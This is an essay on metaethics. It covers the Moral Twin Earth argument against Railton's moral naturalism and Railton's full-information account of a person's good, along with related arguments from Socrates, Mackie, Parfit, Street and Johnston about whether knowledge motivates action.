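A naturalist like Railton identifies rightness with a natural property, much as chemists identify water with H2O. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), Horgan and Timmons argue that realists who rely on this comparison become relativists without meaning to. They name Railton, David Brink and the American naturalist Richard Boyd.

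The argument adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water". According to Putnam, their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, because a word like "water" refers to whatever substance regulates its use. If they said that a glass of H2O wasn't "water", they wouldn't be contradicting us.

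Imagine Moral Twin Earth, where people use the word "right" as we do to guide their choices and to praise and blame each other. Suppose our use of the word responds to whether an act maximises happiness, and theirs to whether it follows a principle that one could will as a universal law. If "right" worked like "water", it would refer to different properties on the two planets. If an Earthling said that it is right to kill one innocent person to save many, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth denied it, both could then be speaking the truth, even though it seems obvious that they disagree.

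Horgan and Timmons infer that moral words don't get their meaning from whichever natural property regulates their use. As Sayre-McCord (1997) explains in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, they think we should translate another community's moral words by looking at the role those words play in guiding behaviour. Noncognitivists will welcome this conclusion, since they think that role gives moral words their meaning.

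Realists have several replies. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen defends Boyd's theory by asking whether the two communities' views would converge if they went on reasoning carefully. If so, they were probably talking about the same property all along. But if their views stayed apart even without bias or other distortions, it is no longer clear that they meant the same thing. This weakens the argument but may not remove the intuition behind it, because even if the two sides never converged, they would still seem to disagree about whether to kill the innocent person.

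Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, explain that intuition differently. They argue that disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes, so people can really disagree even if they mean different things by their words and neither statement contradicts the other. That is plausible, but if the relevant attitudes are being for and against the killing, noncognitivists have long explained moral disagreement the same way. A realist can borrow the explanation, but she would be conceding that the two speakers aren't disagreeing about shared moral facts.

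Sayre-McCord proposes that moral words refer to *moral* kinds. Moral theory has to determine which acts belong together as right, much as chemistry determines which samples of liquid belong together as water. Two communities can then mean the same by "right" while responding to different natural properties. Railton can't easily use this answer, because he wants to justify belief in moral facts by showing that they help explain what happens in the world.

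Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, may be more useful to Railton. Sean Holland had extended the argument to theories that explain moral value by people's responses. Gert replies that the extended argument fails against response-based accounts of more basic notions, such as "harm" and "benefit", from which one could then construct a moral theory. Railton also constructs rightness from what is good for people. However, the two communities could agree about every harm and benefit and still disagree about whether to add them all up, which is close to their disagreement in the original story.

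Railton can also reply that his definition is reforming, so he needn't claim that everyone's word "right" already refers to the property he describes. But philosophers on Moral Twin Earth could offer a reforming definition of their own. We would then have to ask which definition better captures a recognisable notion of rightness and which is more useful in explaining the world. Each side would presumably find its own notion more recognisable, so the choice would depend largely on which definition is more useful in explanation.

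### Whether wrongness explains anything

Railton thinks facts about what ought to be the case can explain events. If a roof collapses under snow, we can say that the rafters ought to have been thicker. This explains the collapse by comparing the roof with what a roof needs to stay up. He argues that, similarly, a society that heavily discounts a group's interests creates a potential for unrest, even if everyone believes the society is just. Unrest puts pressure on others to give those interests more weight. His examples include rebellions against the feudal estates and movements for the vote and for collective bargaining.

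Railton claims only that a mechanism sometimes pushes moral norms in the right direction, and that we can learn about what is right from it. He doesn't claim that history moves steadily towards justice. Plantation slavery in the New World began late in history and lasted for centuries.

Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, doubts that wrongness explains anything. Suppose someone claims that an imaginary country, Arcadia, is unstable because its institutions are wrong. On Railton's account, institutions are wrong if fully informed people who counted everyone's interests equally would disapprove of them. But nobody in Arcadia is fully informed, and the disapproval of hypothetical people can't make a country unstable. A glass may break because it is fragile, but only if someone drops it. Similarly, a tendency to draw disapproval from fully informed, impartial people explains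 nothing if there are no such people.

Perhaps wrongness is instead whatever feature of the institutions would lead ideal judges to disapprove. Different wrong institutions might have quite different features of this kind, in which case calling them wrong would tell us little about their effects. Railton's talk of discounted interests suggests a single feature, but Sinclair argues that none of the ways of understanding it works:

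- If discounting people's interests means leaving them unsatisfied, it explains unrest but isn't the same as wrongness. Any society has to leave some interests unsatisfied, and ideal judges might approve of how it does so.
- If it means not counting people's interests equally, it may be wrong but needn't cause unrest. The lawmakers of a very rich country might think only about high earners and still pass laws that leave everyone well off.
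- If it means both, only the unsatisfied interests explain the unrest. People who go hungry won't be much consoled to hear that the government considered them.

The last claim is the easiest to question. People may put up with hardship more readily when everyone shares it than when they go hungry next to full granaries. If so, unfair treatment would help explain unrest after all. Sinclair's examples don't settle this, and neither do Railton's historical sketches, which he calls one-sided and simple-minded.

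Sinclair suggests that Railton could keep his definition but stop requiring moral facts to explain social events. They could still explain some of our moral beliefs, as when someone comes to think an act is right because he has realised that ideal judges would approve of it. This wouldn't affect Railton's case against the practicality thesis, since the knave can judge himself by a standard that doesn't explain social events such as riots. But it would weaken Railton's reply to a philosopher from Moral Twin Earth who offered a rival definition of "right".

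## Railton's second reply: a person's good is tied to what she would want if informed

Railton's knave can admit that his conduct is unjust and ask why that should matter to him, but it would be much stranger for him to ask this about something he admitted was good for him. In *Facts and Values*, Railton (1986) sets moral value aside and discusses only what is good for a person, as when people ask what kind of life would be good for someone to lead. He thinks this kind of goodness is necessarily linked to motivation. Whatever is valuable in itself for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. He thinks a theory without this connection would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

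Railton can treat rightness and a person's good differently because rightness depends on everyone's interests, while a person's good is her own. Suppose Ana tells Ben that gardening is good for him in itself, but he would find it tedious however much he knew about it and however long he tried it. We would wonder in what sense this good was *his*.

Railton links a person's good to what would attract her in better conditions. This differs from motivational internalism, which is about moral judgments. On his view, something may be good for Ben even if he has never thought about it, or has thought about it and feels nothing because he is badly informed.

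Philosophers often cite Railton's remark about alienation but disagree about what it requires. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, imagines a woman who finds her job meaningless, her family manipulative and her religion humiliating. A theory that implied these things were good for her would seem to take no account of her. On the usual reading, this is because nothing is good for a person unless she values it. Fanciullo thinks this requirement is too strong. Babies and cats don't seem able to value anything, yet health is good for them. And someone who spent his life happily eating, dancing and reading, but didn't value enjoyment, would surely be better off than someone who spent his life staring blankly at a wall. Fanciullo therefore requires only that a person have some positive feeling in connection with what is good for her.

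On Railton's own theory, something is good for a person only if an informed version of her would have a favorable attitude toward that thing itself. The theory can therefore account for people who are wrong about themselves. It is harder to apply to a baby, because a fully informed baby would be very different from an actual one.

### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton sets out the theory in *Moral Realism* with the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and have something familiar, so he craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear fluids would soon help, and would ease his homesickness too.

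Lonnie-Plus is an imagined version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless instrumental rationality. We ask what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want, or to seek, if he were about to be in Lonnie's actual condition. He knows what dehydration does and how unappealing Lonnie will find clear liquids, and he would still want Lonnie to want them. Railton calls the actual person A and the informed one A+, and he distinguishes three things that we might call A's interests.

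| Term | Meaning | Lonnie's case |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective interest | What A wants, consciously or not | Milk |
| Objectified subjective interest | What A+ would want A to want, if A+ were to be in A's place | Clear fluids |
| Objective interest | What A has an interest in because of the facts about A and his situation that A+ would go on | Clear fluids, because Lonnie is dehydrated, could get used to them, can buy them nearby, and so on |

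On this account, something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of his objective interests. It is good in itself for him if we can explain why it is good for him without mentioning any other objective interest.

Railton says the underlying facts give Lonnie an interest in clear fluids, and that this interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them, rather than the reverse. Railton compares this to a lump of uranium that has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. Someone who knew all the relevant physics would be 20% confident that it will decay at that rate, but the chance is one in five because of the laws of physics and the state of the uranium, not because of that person's confidence.

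For Railton, A's good depends on what A+ would want for A rather than what A+ wants for himself. A+ doesn't want more information because he already has all of it, but more information might be very good for A. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's desire to tackle a hard problem is weak evidence of what would be good for the labourer. Smith treats the fully rational person as an adviser for the same reason.

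Railton admits that A+ might be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside when he imagines being A. He compares this to a problem with measuring ordinary preferences, which can change when we ask people about them.

The account doesn't guarantee that a person's good will be admirable. Railton allows that some people, because of the way they are, may need rather unappetising things to flourish. If we object to a cruel desire, he would rather we call it morally bad than insist that satisfying it could never be good for anyone.

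### How people learn what is good for them

No one can consult A+, the fully informed version of herself, so Railton needs to explain how facts about a person's good could affect what she actually wants. He describes a "wants/interests mechanism", which works largely by trial and error.

Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. Still craving something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up and buys a bottle, then another. His mood improves within a few hours, so he takes more back to his hotel, and by morning he feels much better. The next time he is ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or something like it. After several such trips, he has come to want clear liquids when he feels this way and to dislike the thought of milk, though he may never find out that he was dehydrated.

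Railton's general argument for this mechanism is evolutionary. Humans act more on wants than on instincts, so we wouldn't have survived if our wants didn't adjust to our basic needs, for instance if eating nourishing food felt no better than going hungry. The mechanism also works for less basic interests. For example, a student who thinks of himself as a mathematician takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and finds that he would prefer a career in philosophy, which suits him better.

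Railton stresses that the mechanism is unreliable. Many people live out normal lives without recognising some of their most important interests. Culture helps because people can learn from the lives of others, but they can also learn from it to want things that are bad for them.

Facts about a person's good can therefore explain what happens to them. Suppose another traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up and Lonnie doesn't, because Tad's wants were closer to his interests. Lonnie might have been just as convinced that he wanted the right thing, but this wouldn't have helped him. Railton adds some cautious predictions, including that people will usually judge their own interests better than others can, and that they will agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike. These are plausible, but he offers them as widely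 held views, not findings.

### Desire as an expectation

A Humean can easily explain Lonnie's case, since Lonnie wanted to feel better all along and learned from experience how to do so. In his later work, Railton argues that experience can correct desires as well as beliefs about means.

In "Learning as an Inherent Dynamic of Belief and Desire", a chapter in Lauria and Deonna's collection, Railton describes a law graduate who sets her heart on becoming a partner in a leading New York firm. She gets there ahead of schedule and discovers that this isn't the life she wants. Railton thinks the usual explanation, that she always wanted a satisfying life and had a false belief about how to get one, overlooks how desire works. On his account, someone who desires a thing is drawn to it to some degree. This attraction leads her to expect that the thing will be satisfying or beneficial, and motivates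 her to bring it about. The attraction then grows or fades depending on whether experience meets, exceeds or disappoints the expectation. The lawyer's desire faded because life as a partner disappointed hers. Railton thinks belief works in a similar way, with a degree of confidence that produces expectations about the world and rises or falls with their success.

Railton finds support for this in Hume, who observed that people often prefer a small good close at hand to a greater one far off, even when they are fully convinced that the distant one is greater. Their beliefs are not mistaken, so any mistake must be in what they desire.

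Railton also cites research in which dogs still wanted to eat when they saw food, even though a feeding tube kept their stomachs full. This counts against psychologists' earlier view that an animal wants food in order to end the discomfort of hunger. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains such results by separating liking from wanting. The two normally go together, but an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives him any pleasure, and a weak-willed person may find a goal very attractive and do little about it.

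If desire has these two parts, it can have both directions of fit without the incoherence that Humeans find in besires. The attraction can be out of proportion to what the thing is worth, as a belief can fail to match the evidence, while the motivation is directed at changing the world. On this account, Quinn's Radioman lacks the attraction, because he has only a disposition to turn on radios. Railton seems to agree with Quinn that such a man doesn't desire to turn them on, according to a reader's summary of "That Obscure Object, Desire", Railton's 2012 address to the American Philosophical Association.

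A blog post, *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), raises a doubt about how far this extends. Suppose someone wants to try an exotic fruit because she expects a new, pleasant taste. She seems to want the fruit only as a means to the taste. If so, the expectation that experience corrects is an ordinary belief about fruit, and the case fits Hume's view. The doubt is greater for a desire like Ana's that her neighbour be warm, since Ana might never learn how the evening turned out and needn't expect any satisfaction from it. Railton replies that learning is possible even for impersonal desires, so long as the person can detect, perhaps indirectly, a gap between what she imagined and what happened. But he claims to have made the case only for central examples.

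Humeans will find it harder to redescribe the observation about nearby goods as a mistaken belief, though Sinhababu could again appeal to how vivid the nearer good is.

If Railton is right, experience can give people new desires not derived from old ones. This is more than Hume's followers usually allow, but it doesn't show that the rationalist is right. Railton denies that desiring something involves judging it to be good. We can add the idea of goodness to any thought, but we can't make ourselves want something that way. So his account leaves open whether a moral *belief* could produce a desire by itself. He also thinks there may be no desires that reason requires of everyone, only better and worse ways of responding to what happens when we act on the desires we have.

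### Can one mind compare every life?

Lonnie-Plus needs to know some physiology to advise Lonnie about his next drink, but to advise him about how to live, he would have to know what each life open to Lonnie would be like. Sobel and the American philosopher Connie Rosati have argued that nobody could know this. As Shemmer summarises the argument, being fully informed about a life requires experiencing events as a person living that life would. To compare lives, Lonnie-Plus would have to take up all these points of view at once, and some exclude others. Nobody can experience Easter both as a devout nun and as someone who finds religion absurd.

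Even if A+ could live the lives one after another and then compare his memories, he would have to remember each life from some point of view. If he ends up a sceptic, he will remember his years in the convent as a sceptic would, and if he ends up devout, he may remember his sceptical years as a time of blindness.

David Velleman and Don Loeb raise the related problem that there may be no single privileged way of being informed. A person might react differently to the same facts about a war depending on whether she read them in a table, saw photographs or heard them from a survivor, and on the order in which she learned them. If each way of informing Ana would give her different desires, "what Ana would want if fully informed" doesn't pick out anything definite.

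Railton anticipated a worry of this kind in a footnote. He points out that we often know how a small change in someone's beliefs would change what she wants. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change can consist of many small ones, so if their order makes no difference, we might work step by step from A's desires to A+'s. Railton also notes that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. If full information settles everything A+ believes, it may largely settle what A+ wants. With a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, we could drop A+ and refer only to facts about A.

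Railton calls each of these conditions a big "if", and they are more or less what his critics deny. He allows that several lives might be equally good for A, but this covers only lives that A+ finds equally appealing. The problem is different if one informed Ana would choose the convent, another would choose the stage, and nothing makes either the right one to ask. Railton should then probably say that neither life is better for her. This would be a real limit on the theory, though perhaps not an absurd one, and it wouldn't affect cases like Lonnie's.

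### What an informed self could reasonably want

Shemmer sets that objection aside and asks how A+ should decide what to want for A. If A+ wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of toil for A, we would conclude that A+ had a perverse wish to see A suffer, not that toil was good for A. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because a benevolent person tries to promote someone's good, which is what we are trying to define. Shemmer instead requires A+'s wishes to be reasonable and to respect A's autonomy. At a minimum, someone whom A has good reason to trust must be able to see the justification for those wishes.

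Suppose A is about to drink what he thinks is gin but is really bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. It would be unreasonable for A+ to want A's desire to vanish for no reason that A could understand. A+ also can't pretend that A already knows everything, since he would then be advising a copy of himself. According to Shemmer, the best version is that A+ may want A to want something only if it would be rational for A to adopt that desire on learning what A+ wants for him. This gives the right answer about the lemonade, because A could check what is in the glass.

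Railton's theory gives the wrong answer about a man who is in the mood for the latest Bond film. It is a good action film, but watching it will make him wish he were watching something subtler. He would have had a much better evening if he had wanted to see a drama and gone to one. Yet nothing he now wants, and no evidence he could check, would justify changing his mind. Shemmer concludes that the man's informed self, A+, can't reasonably want him to prefer the drama, so the theory can't explain why preferring it would have been better for him. Similarly, a man who hates gay people might have an informed self who had got over his prejudice and was far happier, but he would have no grounds for thinking that this self was sane.

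Railton's best reply is that his account depends only on what A+ would want A to seek, so A+ need not offer advice that A could rationally accept. He expects people's desires to improve in ways they can't justify, as Lonnie's did when he happened to see a sign for 7-Up. If the Bond fan's friend has a spare ticket for the drama, A+ can hope that the fan takes it on a whim, which hardly violates his autonomy.

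Railton can also answer the point about the perverse adviser, because A+ has to consider what he would want if he were in A's place, where he would be the one doing the toiling. But this reply assumes that A+ cares about himself in A's condition. Someone used to knowing everything might find the prospect of being A so dismal that he would hardly care how A's life went.

### Things that are good in themselves

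Lonnie's case is also easy because everybody assumes that health is good for him. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, discusses a good that is less obvious and isn't a means to anything else. David is miserable in a foreign country and feels like turning on the radio, although only boring news is on. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. Suppose that listening to music is good in itself for David, so an informed David would want him to go. Zhuang considers three ways we could tell this from the facts about David and finds a problem with each.

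- We can't tell. Then David's good seems to depend on personal desires that the theory hasn't explained, and the account threatens to become circular.
- We can tell from what David is like now, for example from his being a music fan. Then his good depends on his present state of mind, which a realist shouldn't accept. The answer also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it.
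- We can tell from what David would be like if he were informed. But if the actual David feels nothing for music, it is unclear why this should give him a reason to go.

The first two problems seem manageable. There can be facts that we are unable to discover, and the facts Railton has in mind are about how David would respond to music, not about what he thinks is good for him. Railton also accepts that a person's good depends on her psychology. He says only that it doesn't depend on her opinion of what her good is, just as her weight may depend on her past choices but not on what she would like to weigh.

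The third problem is more serious. A partial answer is that David's informed self, A+, has to consider David's actual tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. A+ wouldn't want him to go if he would be bored all evening, but if he would be enchanted by the second song, it seems odd to deny that going would be good for him. This still doesn't explain why that fact should matter to David now, while he is sitting by the radio.

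### Why the actual person should care

Suppose Ana is convinced that a fully informed Ana would want her to leave the city and live by the sea. She can still ask whether to go. A noncognitivist will say that this is a question about what to do, and that a fact about an imaginary person can't settle it. On this view, when Ana decides that moving would be good for her, she comes to favour it, and that is why her decision motivates her to go.

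Rosati gives a version of this challenge that doesn't depend on noncognitivism. After so much new knowledge and experience, the informed Ana may have a very different personality, and the actual Ana might object that this person is "not really her". The process might even have given her traits that Ana finds repugnant. But Shemmer reports that Rosati isn't sure how strong the objection is. Rosati allows that the informed point of view can have authority for Ana if it addresses the concerns that made her look for a wider view.

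David Enoch asks why we should correct people's desires at all if desires are what make things good. We repair a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be right and repairs would be pointless. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends informed desires against this charge, despite his own doubts about comparing lives. He says that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. People who test ice cream might clean their palates between flavours so that they respond to the ice cream and not to a lingering taste. This makes sense even if a flavour is best for them only because they like it. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, with whom she is badly matched, wants a marriage that is different from the one she would have with him.

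This is a good answer to Enoch, and it gives Ana some reason to listen to her informed self, who knows what the coast is really like rather than how the brochure presents it. It helps less when information would change Ana's tastes as well as her beliefs about the options, as it did for the labourer who came to love mathematics.

Railton's answer to the noncognitivist begins with the concerns that Rosati mentions. People usually wonder whether something they want is really good for them because they suspect that they know too little, or that they are giving a few striking features too much weight. Ana would worry less if she learned that she would still want to move if she knew everything, and more if she learned that with that knowledge she would want her actual self not to want to move. If she became vividly convinced of the latter, she would presumably count it against moving.

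He then concedes that reason or logic may not require Ana to bring her desire into line with this belief, and that the adjustment may be "merely psychological". Smith, whose analysis is otherwise similar, says that reason does require it. Railton doesn't think the concession weakens his position, since a naturalistic theory of value starts from psychological facts like this one.

On Railton's theory, Ana could accept every fact about her informed self and still stay where she is without reasoning badly. The theory satisfies his rule against alienation, because the rule concerns what would attract her if she were informed, and the informed Ana would be drawn to the move. But believing that she would be drawn to it might not motivate her. She resembles the knave in this respect, although plenty of people are indifferent to justice and hardly anyone is indifferent to what they would want for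 themselves if they knew better.

A noncognitivist can reply that this common concern is itself a desire, and that without it the fact about A+ would motivate nobody. Railton can agree. He needs the fact to make it true that moving would be good for Ana, but her desires can motivate her to pack.

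## Whether full knowledge would lead an agent to act well

Ana can accept every fact about what her fully informed self would want for her and still not pack. A follower of Plato will suspect that she doesn't know enough yet. We often say of a cruel or selfish person that he doesn't really understand what he is doing, as if understanding would stop him. But "full knowledge" can mean at least three things:

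- Knowing every non-moral fact, including what people want. Ben would know the temperature next door, what it is doing to his neighbour's chest, and how badly she wants a heater.
- Knowing which acts are right. Ben would know that he ought to take the heater round.
- Knowing by acquaintance, as one knows what pain is like. Ben would know how it feels to sit in that flat.

Someone can have one sort of knowledge without the others. A doctor who has never had a migraine may know everything about its causes without knowing how it feels. Ben might learn from a friend whose judgment he trusts that he ought to help, without seeing why. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who knew all the non-moral facts could work out what is right. On Railton's theory this person could, because rightness consists in natural facts about people's interests. Parfit thinks this person might still not know some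 truths about reasons.

### Socrates on wrongdoing as ignorance

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. Most people, he says, think that a man can know what is best and not do it, because pleasure, fear or anger gets the better of him. They picture knowledge as a slave that the passions drag about. (Hume later thought that this was reason's proper place.)

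Socrates gets these people to agree that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. Suppose a man eats a rich meal that he knows will make him ill. They would say that pleasure got the better of him. But if pleasure is the good, then he chose something bad because the good got the better of him, which is ridiculous. Socrates thinks the man must have misjudged the amounts of pleasure and pain, so what people call giving in to pleasure is ignorance. Near pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as near objects do, and a skill of measuring them correctly would save us from such mistakes.

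This argument assumes that everyone already wants the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Knowledge only tells them how to get it, which Hume could accept, so the argument doesn't show that knowledge can motivate without a desire. The argument is also about what is good for the person who acts. Ben may know that staying in is wrong but correctly calculate that it is more pleasant. To show that Ben would help, Socrates also needs the claim, which he defends in other dialogues, that acting unjustly is bad for the person who does it.

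Some cases of weakness also don't look like mistakes in measurement. People put off going to the dentist even when they know how much worse the tooth will get. Aristotle complained that Socrates's view contradicts what we plainly observe, though he allowed that a weak-willed person may have knowledge only in the way that a drunk man reciting verses does. A defender of Socrates can likewise say that such people don't *really* know, but if he counts knowledge as real only when the person acts on it, he has made his claim true by definition.

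### Mackie's objection to Plato

On Mackie's reading, knowledge of Plato's Form of the Good both directs people and compels them to act, and knowledge of any objective value would have to do the same. The demand to pursue the value would somehow be part of the value itself and would not depend on the nature of the person who knew it.

Mackie thought that no fact could move everyone who knew it to act, regardless of what they wanted. He argued that such a fact would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need an equally strange faculty to detect it. Philosophers call this the argument from queerness.

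A realist can agree that no fact would motivate everyone who knew it, since her view doesn't claim that any would. When the interviewer in Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995) raised Mackie's objection, Parfit answered that beliefs about reasons need not motivate anyone. Korsgaard's example of a depressed person who still believes that she has a reason to act had persuaded him of this. When people do act on such a belief, he said, they are moved by the belief rather than the fact itself, perhaps with the help of a standing desire to do what they have reason to do. He also thought that if we reject reasons for acting as too strange to exist, we should reject reasons for believing too, and might then as well give up philosophy and science.

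Some error theorists agree that motivation isn't the problem. Jonas Olson prefers a version of Mackie's argument about facts that *favour* certain acts, whatever the agent's ends. He finds this relation metaphysically mysterious. Timothy Williamson replies in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021) that a relation is the same however we describe it. If torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, then "tortures for fun" and "wrongly tortures for fun" apply to the same people in every possible situation. On Williamson's theory, the two phrases refer to the same relation, and nobody finds it mysterious when it is described as "tortures for fun".

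This reply will satisfy only those who share Williamson's theory of relations. But neither he nor Parfit needs a fact that compels action. The drawback is that, on their views, someone might know all the moral facts and do nothing, which Plato ruled out.

### Agony on a future Tuesday

Philosophers also consider imaginary agents who are as well informed and efficient as Railton's A+. Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Given a choice between agony on Tuesday and mild pain on Monday or Wednesday, he chooses the agony. He knows that it will hurt just as much as on any other day and that he will be the one in pain. In Parfit's original version, he minds the pain in the normal way once Tuesday comes.

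The man measures his pains correctly, so Socrates's explanation doesn't apply to him. He also knows by acquaintance what agony is like, assuming he has already been in agony on a few Tuesdays.

Parfit calls this attitude irrational. He says there is a reason not to prefer the agony, because it will be much worse, and its coming on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He compares this attitude with the common one of caring more about the near future than the distant future, which leads people to postpone an ordeal even when they know the delay will make it worse. Indifference to Tuesdays differs only in being more obviously arbitrary.

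The American philosopher Sharon Street, a constructivist about reasons, defended the man in 2009. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, describes her theory as a cognitivist form of anti-realism that is meant to assume nothing about what is valuable, yet lets people be mistaken about what is normatively true for them. Roughly, a person's reasons are whatever follows from her own values together with the non-moral facts. Most of us often get this wrong, but someone whose values fit together perfectly and who knows all the facts could not be mistaken about her reasons.

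According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two ways of imagining the man. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, so his earlier selves plot to make him suffer on Tuesday to spare themselves some lesser pain, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot. In the second, he stays indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he has it. He may then be as calm as a Buddhist monk who detaches himself from the pain of hot coals, and hardly suffer. Imagined this way, he no longer seems so obviously irrational.

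The post's objection is that if the man doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, he may simply prefer to have pain when it won't make him suffer. We can test this by offering him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will give him the complete experience of suffering, if necessary by convincing him on Tuesday that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems just as irrational as before.

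This seems right about the example, but Street could still say that a man who calmly chose the machine on Tuesday would be very strange but not mistaken. We may feel that he must be irrational only because his values are so far from ours.

We can also criticise him without believing in reasons that are independent of desire. Shemmer explains in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that some subjectivists treat only present desires as fundamental sources of reasons, while others include future desires. If future desires count, the man in Parfit's original version has a reason to avoid the agony, because on Tuesday he will desperately want it to stop.

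That criticism doesn't work against Caligula. Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer and will never regret it. On Street's theory, he has reason to torture people for fun. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), part of her reply is that we should set aside our intuitions about *moral* reasons, which may differ from what a person has reason to do overall. We could then say that Caligula's conduct is morally monstrous, much as Railton says that the knave's is unjust, and still accept that Caligula makes no mistake by his own standards.

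Not all constructivists accept this. Kantians such as Korsgaard hope to find, in the practical reason that all agents share, a requirement that even Caligula breaks. Humeans such as Street look instead to each person's particular values. As Walden describes the dispute, Humeans see no ground for saying that someone has a reason to avoid a pain, or to ease another's suffering, if her own outlook gives her none.

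Parfit takes the Tuesday case to show that a preference can be irrational even if it rests on no false belief and the person pursues it efficiently. He concludes that the fact that an experience would be agony gives anyone a reason to avoid it, whatever they want. Street takes the two cases to show that what matters to a person depends on the values they happen to start with, so her view doesn't need the convergence that Smith once hoped to prove. But both describe agents who know all the non-moral facts and aren't moved by them as we would be.

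If Parfit is right, the man could still learn that he has a reason to choose the milder pain. But Parfit denies that beliefs about reasons must motivate, so learning this might not change what the man does, though it would make it easier to call him irrational.

### What feeling reveals

Perhaps Caligula knows that his victims are in pain but doesn't know how terrible that is. Mark Johnston argues for something like this in *The Authority of Affect* (2001). By "affect" he means, roughly, feeling drawn to things or repelled by them. He thinks appropriate affect reveals how appealing or repellent things really are. Just as we need to see cherry red to know much about that shade, we need to feel the particular charm or horror of a thing to know it. On this view, an agent without affect would lack knowledge as well as a motive.

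Johnston starts from actions that seem senseless to the person who does them. Adapting Quinn's example of Radioman, he imagines having a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise. The urge would move him, but he wouldn't understand why he was doing it. He compares this with a kind of clairvoyance in which someone acquires detailed beliefs about the next room without any images or sounds. She would wonder why she believed them, whereas someone who hears the neighbours through the wall doesn't wonder. Johnston thinks this is because hearing puts us in touch with what is going on next door, and he thinks feeling can similarly put us in touch with what is good or bad about a thing.

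A person can judge that an action is worthwhile and still not feel drawn to do it. Johnston describes a lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time. He begins to hear his own words as if he were overhearing a stranger in a bus station. He still believes the course is good for his students, who seem to be enjoying it, but he no longer finds anything appealing in what he is doing and has to force himself to finish.

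Johnston can connect knowledge with motive because affect both reveals value and motivates people. Suppose a gardener imagines cherry laurels next to rhododendrons and recoils at the garish clash. She notices the clash by recoiling, and the recoil also puts her off planting them together. When someone discovers a value in this way, Johnston says, the motive is practically guaranteed. He calls this the best he can do for internalism, which he considers too ambitious as it stands.

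This only partly supports Socrates, because even an agent acquainted with every value might not do what is right. The lecturer's belief outlasts his feeling. A chess master may still see deeply into a position after he has stopped caring about the game, although Johnston expects the ability to fade. Johnston also thinks that affect reveals far more goods than anyone could pursue, so we need considered judgments to choose between them. These judgments summarise what we have felt and how it turned out, and they may move us less than what is in front of us. Someone with good grounds for avoiding oysters can still find a plate of them irresistible.

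A Humean will say that Johnston has reintroduced desire, and Johnston himself calls the state "affective desire". If he is right, it may still be true that every action needs a desire. But he rejects Hume's claim that passions represent nothing. On Johnston's account, Ben's indifference could be a kind of blindness. This is still less than a rationalist wants, because the knowledge that moves people then depends on feeling. Ben couldn't acquire it by reasoning alone if he had never felt anything of the right kind.

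The account also depends heavily on what "appropriate" means. Caligula has feelings too, and he finds torture appealing. Johnston can say that Caligula's feelings distort the facts, as shame can make someone hear an insult where there is none. Street will ask why our feelings, rather than Caligula's, should count as accurate.

Johnston's best answer comes from how we treat disagreement. If a tea gives one person pleasant hallucinations but doesn't affect others, she concludes that it is hallucinogenic *for her*. But if others are unmoved by a scene she finds beautiful, she concludes that either she was wrong or they are missing something. This describes how we think about beauty, but it doesn't prove that there is anything to miss. Wedgwood (*Sensing values?*, 2001) argues that Johnston hasn't ruled out two rival explanations: that we project our feelings onto the world, or that values are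 dispositions to cause feelings. Wedgwood adds that feelings might disclose values even if they aren't literally a way of sensing them.

### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding what to do

We can set feeling aside and grant that people know many moral facts. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Williamson argues that philosophers have wrongly treated values as exceptional and mysterious. He notes in his earlier paper that "good" combines freely with other words, as in "Four good nurses helped", so a theory of meaning that works for "four" and "nurses" should also work for "good". He prefers a theory on which every meaningful predicate picks out a property. He concludes that when we call things good or wrong, we often state mind-independent truths, and often know them.

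Street's objection to a related kind of realism was that another community might use "good" for a different property, and that no independent standard would make either use better. Williamson replies that the same is true of "water" on Earth and Twin Earth, and that "Parochialism does not entail relativism." Each community may be interested only in its own liquid, but what its chemists say about that liquid is true whatever anyone thinks.

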